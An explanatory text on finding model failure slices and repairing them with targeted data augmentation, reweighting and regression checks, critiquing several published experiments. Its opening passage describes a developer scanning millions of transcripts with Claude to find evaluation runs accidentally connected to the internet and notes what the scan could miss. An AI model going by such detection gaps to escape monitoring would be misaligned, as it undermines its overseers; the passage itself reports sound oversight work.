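Developers can also search records of what models have already done. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic first scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged.

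The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, which helped trace them to the misconfiguration. Part of the fault lay in the test, as it does with mislabelled images.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, much like recovering a planted failure. But even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents, Anthropic could conclude with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of them (0.05^(1/4)). Incidents that left no sign of internet access in the transcript would never have reached the second stage.

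## Actionable slices and targeted data augmentation

After confirming a described failure on new data, a developer still has to decide whether and how to fix it. A slice is actionable if she can find or make new examples of it, if the cause of the errors suggests a remedy, and if the benefit justifies the effort.

Many real failures can't be fixed by collecting more examples of them. A description like "certain variants of the digit 3" is too vague to guide image collection, and adding more of the mislabelled landbirds in Waterbirds would make the problem worse.

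The benefit depends on the rest of the data as well as on the group:

errors avoided = (inputs in the group × fall in their error rate) − (inputs elsewhere × rise in their error rate)

Suppose a model handles a million inputs a year, 1% of them belong to a failing group, and a repair raises accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points. The model then makes 2,000 fewer errors a year on that group. If the repair also lowers accuracy on all other inputs by 0.2 points, it adds 1,980 errors, for a net reduction of only 20. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Missing a collapsed lung in an undiagnosed patient is worse than missing one that a doctor is already treating.

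The usual repair is targeted data augmentation, which means adding training examples chosen or generated to represent the failing group.

### Misread concepts and rare combinations

CB-SLICE's keywords suggest whether a concept bottleneck model failed to identify the concepts or to predict the right label from them. Konforti and colleagues propose different data for each kind of failure.

If the network misreads a concept, it needs more varied examples of that concept. One suggested fix for the 3s that the network read as 2s is targeted augmentation to separate the two digits. Adding ordinary 3s would be inefficient because only about 2% of right-hand 3s lead to errors, so 1,000 new ones would probably include about 20 useful ones. A developer with a pool of labelled 3s could instead keep those to which the network assigns a high probability of being 2s.

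If the network reads every concept correctly and still gives the wrong label, the combination is probably rare in the training set, which needs more examples of it. Konforti and colleagues give the example of blond men without big noses in CelebA. Raising their share among men from about 1.5% to 22%, the share among women, would take about 26 new images for every 100 men already in the training set. The set would then contain more than 18 times as many such men as before. Full parity is probably unnecessary, but nobody has measured how many images would be enough.

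The second diagnosis is easy to check because the label predictor takes only concepts as input. A developer could keep the rest of the network fixed, add rows such as "1 on the left, 1 on the right, not red" with the correct sum, and retrain the label predictor without any new images. If the errors persisted, she would know to look for another cause.

Some failures fit both diagnoses. If the network misjudged the size of landbirds over water because small birds over water are rare in the training data, adding more photographs of small birds on land would not help much.

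Konforti and colleagues don't test either remedy. They leave combining CB-SLICE with a repair method to future work, so the evidence on whether such repairs work comes from other methods.

### Finding more real examples

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused model failures, then fixed them with real photographs. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses, and removed most of one class from each superclass in the training set. For example, they removed most of the beavers from the aquatic mammals superclass.

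For each larger class, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The classifier's boundary defines a direction in which images get harder. From a pool of unused images, they added the ones furthest in that direction to the training set. This improved accuracy on the rare classes more than adding random images or the images on which the model was least confident, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

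The selection needs no description in words, but the pool has to contain the failing group. *HiBug2* gets around this by searching the web. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, the researchers downloaded 5,000 images, set aside 250 as a test set and picked 500 of the rest that matched the worst slices. They used existing datasets for two other tasks and compared the results with random selection and with HiBug, an earlier version of the method:

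| Added images | Classifying bears (accuracy) | Estimating poses (average precision) | Detecting objects (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| Chosen at random | 81.7% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| Chosen by HiBug | 83.2% | 83.1% | 67.3% |
| Chosen by HiBug2 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 68.3% |

For bears, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained. The original training images came from ImageNet, while the new images and the test images both came from the web, so adding any web images would have made the training data more like the test data. Without the random-image comparison, targeting would appear to have added all 5.9 points instead of 2.2. Targeting mattered much more in object detection, where random images added only 0.4 of the 3.2 points.

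The figures are averages over five runs, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. But the 2.2-point difference between HiBug2 and random selection for bears amounts to only five or six of the 250 test images, and another 250 images could easily give a different result. The experiment also measures overall performance, so it supports the selection method but doesn't confirm any particular slice.

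### Generating the missing examples

Jain and colleagues also tried image generation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a fairly weak classifier on a fifth of the data. Their method described the cat images that were hard for the classifier as "a white cat on the grass" and the easy ones as "a cat inside". They generated three sets of images, each with 100 per class, using the hard caption, the easy caption or a plain "a photo of a cat", and retrained the classifier's last layer with each set in turn.

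On the real test images most similar to the hard caption, the images generated from that caption helped more than the plain ones. The easy caption had no such advantage on easy test images, which suggests that the gain wasn't just from matching generated images to similar test images. This is a good control, although the easy test images had less room for improvement.

A caption leaves most of the picture to the generator, so the new images may look quite unlike the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, edit existing training images instead. The method has four steps:

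1. Find attributes that are rare and on which the model is less accurate than average, such as red hair.
2. Extract the outlines from a training image and have an image generator redraw it with the new attribute and the same label.
3. Ask a vision-language model whether the image shows the attribute and still fits its label, and discard it if not.
4. Add the remaining images to the training set and train again.

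Generating 1,000 images takes about an hour on one GPU, and checking them takes ten minutes. About 70% to 80% pass. The check is necessary because in one example the generator was supposed to make someone's hair red but turned the background red instead.

The main task was to recognise whether a person in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick, with 80,000 training images and 20,000 validation images. For the first two networks below, Xu and colleagues targeted red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. For the third, which has the same architecture as CLIP, they replaced red hair with yellow. The table shows overall accuracy after adding 1,000 images:

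| Added images | ResNet | Vision transformer | CLIP architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.68% | 85.07% | 89.85% |
| Outline-guided images, untargeted | 90.71% | 85.39% | 89.91% |
| Partly covered faces, untargeted | 90.81% | 87.45% | 90.01% |
| Generated from the class name | 90.87% | 85.65% | 89.86% |
| Generated from a description of failing attributes | 90.93% | 87.60% | 90.03% |
| SafeFix | 91.69% | 87.65% | 90.72% |

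SafeFix did best with all three networks, but for the vision transformer, untargeted augmentation achieved nearly all of the same improvement. With 10,000 images, untargeted images of covered faces did better than SafeFix (87.88% vs. 87.08%).

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a targeted repair. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added 10,000 images of red-haired people to the ResNet's training data. It then classified 567 of the 621 red-haired people in the validation set correctly, up from 559. Over the whole validation set, it classified roughly 200 more people correctly, so red-haired people accounted for only about 4% of the improvement. Since they make up 3% of the validation set, they gained hardly more than everyone else.

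The network may not have had much of a problem with red hair before the repair. Xu and colleagues count an attribute as a failure if accuracy is at least one percentage point below average. With 621 images, accuracy would fall that far below average by chance about 20% of the time, even if the model were no worse on that group than usual. The paper also gives two figures for accuracy on red hair before the repair, 89.0% and 90.0%, and only the first is low enough to count as a failure.

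Their most informative experiment compares two attributes on the third network. Both red and yellow hair were rare, but the network did worse than average only on yellow hair. Adding yellow-haired faces improved accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.14%, whereas adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81%. This is reasonable evidence that the diagnosis mattered. Yet adding red-haired faces improved overall accuracy about as much as adding yellow-haired faces did, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought both repairs had worked.

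The effects on some groups are also measured on very few images. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, such as backpacks and desks, SafeFix raised accuracy on pink objects from 69.90% to 74.76%, which corresponds to a rise from 72 to 77 out of 103 images. The rise for fabric objects, from 65.85% to 75.61%, could be as few as four more correctly classified images out of 41.

### Reweighting examples the developer already has

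A developer who already has plenty of the right examples can give them more weight in training. *GH-ESD* did this for bicycles partly hidden by a person. It took the description from its benchmark and used a vision-language model to find matching bicycles among 3,252 COCO training photographs. A slice is actionable largely because its description can be applied to another dataset in this way.

They fine-tuned an existing detector in two ways. The first, plain fine-tuning, used the bicycle photographs as they were. The second grouped objects by class and by whether the photograph probably showed a partly hidden bicycle. It averaged the loss within each group, weighted the groups equally at first, then gradually shifted weight towards those with the highest loss.

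| Detector | Average precision on bicycles | Average recall on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Reweighted fine-tuning | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The reweighted version beat plain fine-tuning by five points, a large gain that varied very little over three runs. But its learning rate was also five times higher, which changed the detector more at every step and might alone explain much of the difference.

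The gradual shift in weight can hardly have contributed. At each step, the method multiplies a group's weight by

e^(0.00001 × loss)

and training lasted about 2,000 steps. Even if one group's loss stayed a full point higher than another's throughout, it would end up with only 2% more weight. The equal starting weights may have mattered more, since they make a small group count as much as a large one. Running plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, and reweighting with photographs assigned to groups at random, would help separate these explanations. The table also covers all bicycles, so it doesn't show whether the detector got better at finding the partly hidden ones.

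### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

It is tempting to treat a repair as a test of the explanation behind it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the diagnosis is right, training examples that address the cause will raise accuracy on the failing group.
2. The developer added such examples.
3. Accuracy on the group rose.
4. Therefore, the diagnosis is right.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because accuracy could have risen for another reason. We must also assume that accuracy probably wouldn't have risen as much if the diagnosis were wrong. How strongly a repair supports the diagnosis depends almost entirely on that assumption.

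Suppose a developer thinks a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and that a repair based on a right diagnosis works 90% of the time. If a repair based on a wrong diagnosis would still work 60% of the time, because extra data usually helps, then a successful repair should raise her confidence in the diagnosis only to 60%. If a repair based on a wrong diagnosis would work only 10% of the time, a successful repair should raise her confidence to 90%.

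The listed premises can fail too. The first is false if the developer adds too few examples or if the model is too small to learn the distinction, so a failed repair doesn't refute a diagnosis. The second is false if a generator colors the background red instead of the hair. The third is doubtful if the developer measures the improvement on the same examples that prompted the repair.

This last problem affects SafeFix, since Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the failing attributes and to score the repairs. If a group looked weak partly because of bad luck in one training run, it would probably improve in the next run even without new data. HiBug2 avoids this by using a separate test set.

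Another risk of generated images is that generators can leave traces that a network learns to exploit. Xu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on generated faces and tested it on other generated faces. It scored 91.2% with their images and 81.7% with HiBug's. They take the higher score as a sign that their images are accurate and consistent, but a network could also score well by learning the generator's quirks, so a repair's effect on real photographs has to be measured on real photographs.

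To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train several versions of the model with the same settings and number of steps:

| What she adds | What it would rule out if the targeted repair does better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A lucky second run, or longer training |
| As many random real examples, with the same mix of classes | More data of any kind |
| As many images from the same generator, without the suspected attribute | Artefacts of generation |
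| As many examples of another rare group, on which the model does well | A general benefit from unusual examples |
| Examples from the failing group that lack the suspected cause | A correct description with the wrong cause |

She would then compare all the versions on new, real examples that fit the description. Each version needs several runs, and the test set has to be fairly large. If two versions differ on 15% of the images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about √(0.15/n) for n images, which is 2.4 percentage points for 250 images and 1.2 for 1,000.

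None of the experiments above includes every row. HiBug2 includes the second, Xu and colleagues' comparison of hair colours includes the fourth, and Jain and colleagues' three captions come close to the third and fourth.

The last row is the hardest to arrange and the most relevant to an explanation like CB-SLICE's. Suppose a developer adds landbirds on water to the training data and the model stops failing on them. This could happen whether the model had relied on the water directly or the water had led it to misjudge the birds' size. The repair confirms that the model can learn the group, but doesn't show which cause was responsible. The developer could distinguish the two causes by adding landbirds on water whose size the model already judges correctly. If that fixed the remaining failures, the size error probably wasn't the main cause.

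Different diagnoses can also lead to equally good repairs. *GH-ESD* compares classifiers repaired with slices from four discovery methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 88.9% and 90.4%, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.8 points, so the result barely distinguishes the methods. But on CelebA it ranged from 60.0% to 88.2%, which shows that a repair can go badly when the slices are poor or unsuited to it.

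### Harm to other groups

A repair can move errors around instead of removing them. *HiBug2* tested this by fine-tuning its bear classifier on 20 images from one error slice, white teddy bears that were sitting down:

| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| In the repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| In slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

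The researchers attribute the drop in the last row to overfitting on the new images. If the 3.8-point loss applies to ten times as many images as the 37.5-point gain, the classifier makes more errors than before.

All 20 images showed teddy bears, so the classifier may just have learned to answer "teddy bear" more often. This would improve accuracy on the slice and on overlapping slices of teddy bears, while making the classifier worse at recognising other bears. Fine-tuning on 20 images of teddy bears that were neither white nor sitting would show whether the improvement depended on matching the slice's description. Either way, mixing the new images with the original training data would probably reduce the loss of accuracy on other bears.

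The model's structure can also cause side effects. If a label predictor only adds up a weight for each concept, it can't give blond hair a different weight for men and women. Training it on more blond men will make blond hair a weaker sign that someone is a woman, so it may misclassify some blond women it used to classify correctly. More data can't remove that trade-off, although a more flexible label predictor might.

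Xu and colleagues say that SafeFix doesn't introduce new failures. When they targeted all three attributes together, the number of rare, underperforming attributes on CelebA fell from ten to four. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that no new failures appeared, since the network could have lost eight and gained two. Adding only sad faces left seven, even though it gave the ResNet its best overall accuracy (91.76%, with 10,000 images). A developer who chose the repair with the best overall accuracy would therefore have left more attributes underperforming.

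An engineer should compare a model's performance on every known group before and after a repair. Some groups will get worse by chance whenever she retrains the model, so the fair comparison is with a version retrained without the added data. For rare groups, she may need to collect more test images first, or she could miss a serious drop in performance.

### Training language models on their failures

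Huang and colleagues trained language models on failures that ProbeLLM had found, and the gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples. The repair therefore needs little data, but it is unclear whether the models overcame several specific weaknesses or got used to the style of GPT-5.2's questions and the expected form of answer.

To check whether training fixes specific failure modes, a developer could train a model on half of ProbeLLM's failure-mode clusters and test it on new questions from both halves. If the model improved equally on both, it probably learned something general, and the improvement would be little evidence that the individual descriptions were right.

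Wrong reference answers do more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns them. If 8% of the apparent failures are really errors in the reference answers, as could be the case for Llama 3.1 8B, a training set of 200 would contain 16 wrong answers. Having people check the answers would be worthwhile for a set this small.

A language model can also learn a correction too broadly. Suppose it fails on problems about trains that leave at different times, and a developer trains it only on those. The model might then allow for a delay even when both trains leave together, and fail problems it used to solve. Forge, a 2026 method for generating training data from failures, addresses this by including examples where a correction should apply and examples where it should not. ProbeLLM's pairs of failures and similar successes could supply both kinds.

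The work on Xiaomi-OCR-0, a document-reading model from 2026, combines failure-guided data with a frozen validation set and regression checks, which test whether the model now fails at things it used to get right. Freezing the set keeps scores comparable between rounds of repairs and stops new training examples from leaking into it.

However, a frozen set becomes less useful if developers keep using it to choose between repairs, so they should retest the chosen repair on new examples. If they try 20 repairs that have no effect, and chance moves each score by about half a point, the best repair will appear to raise the score by about 0.9 points.
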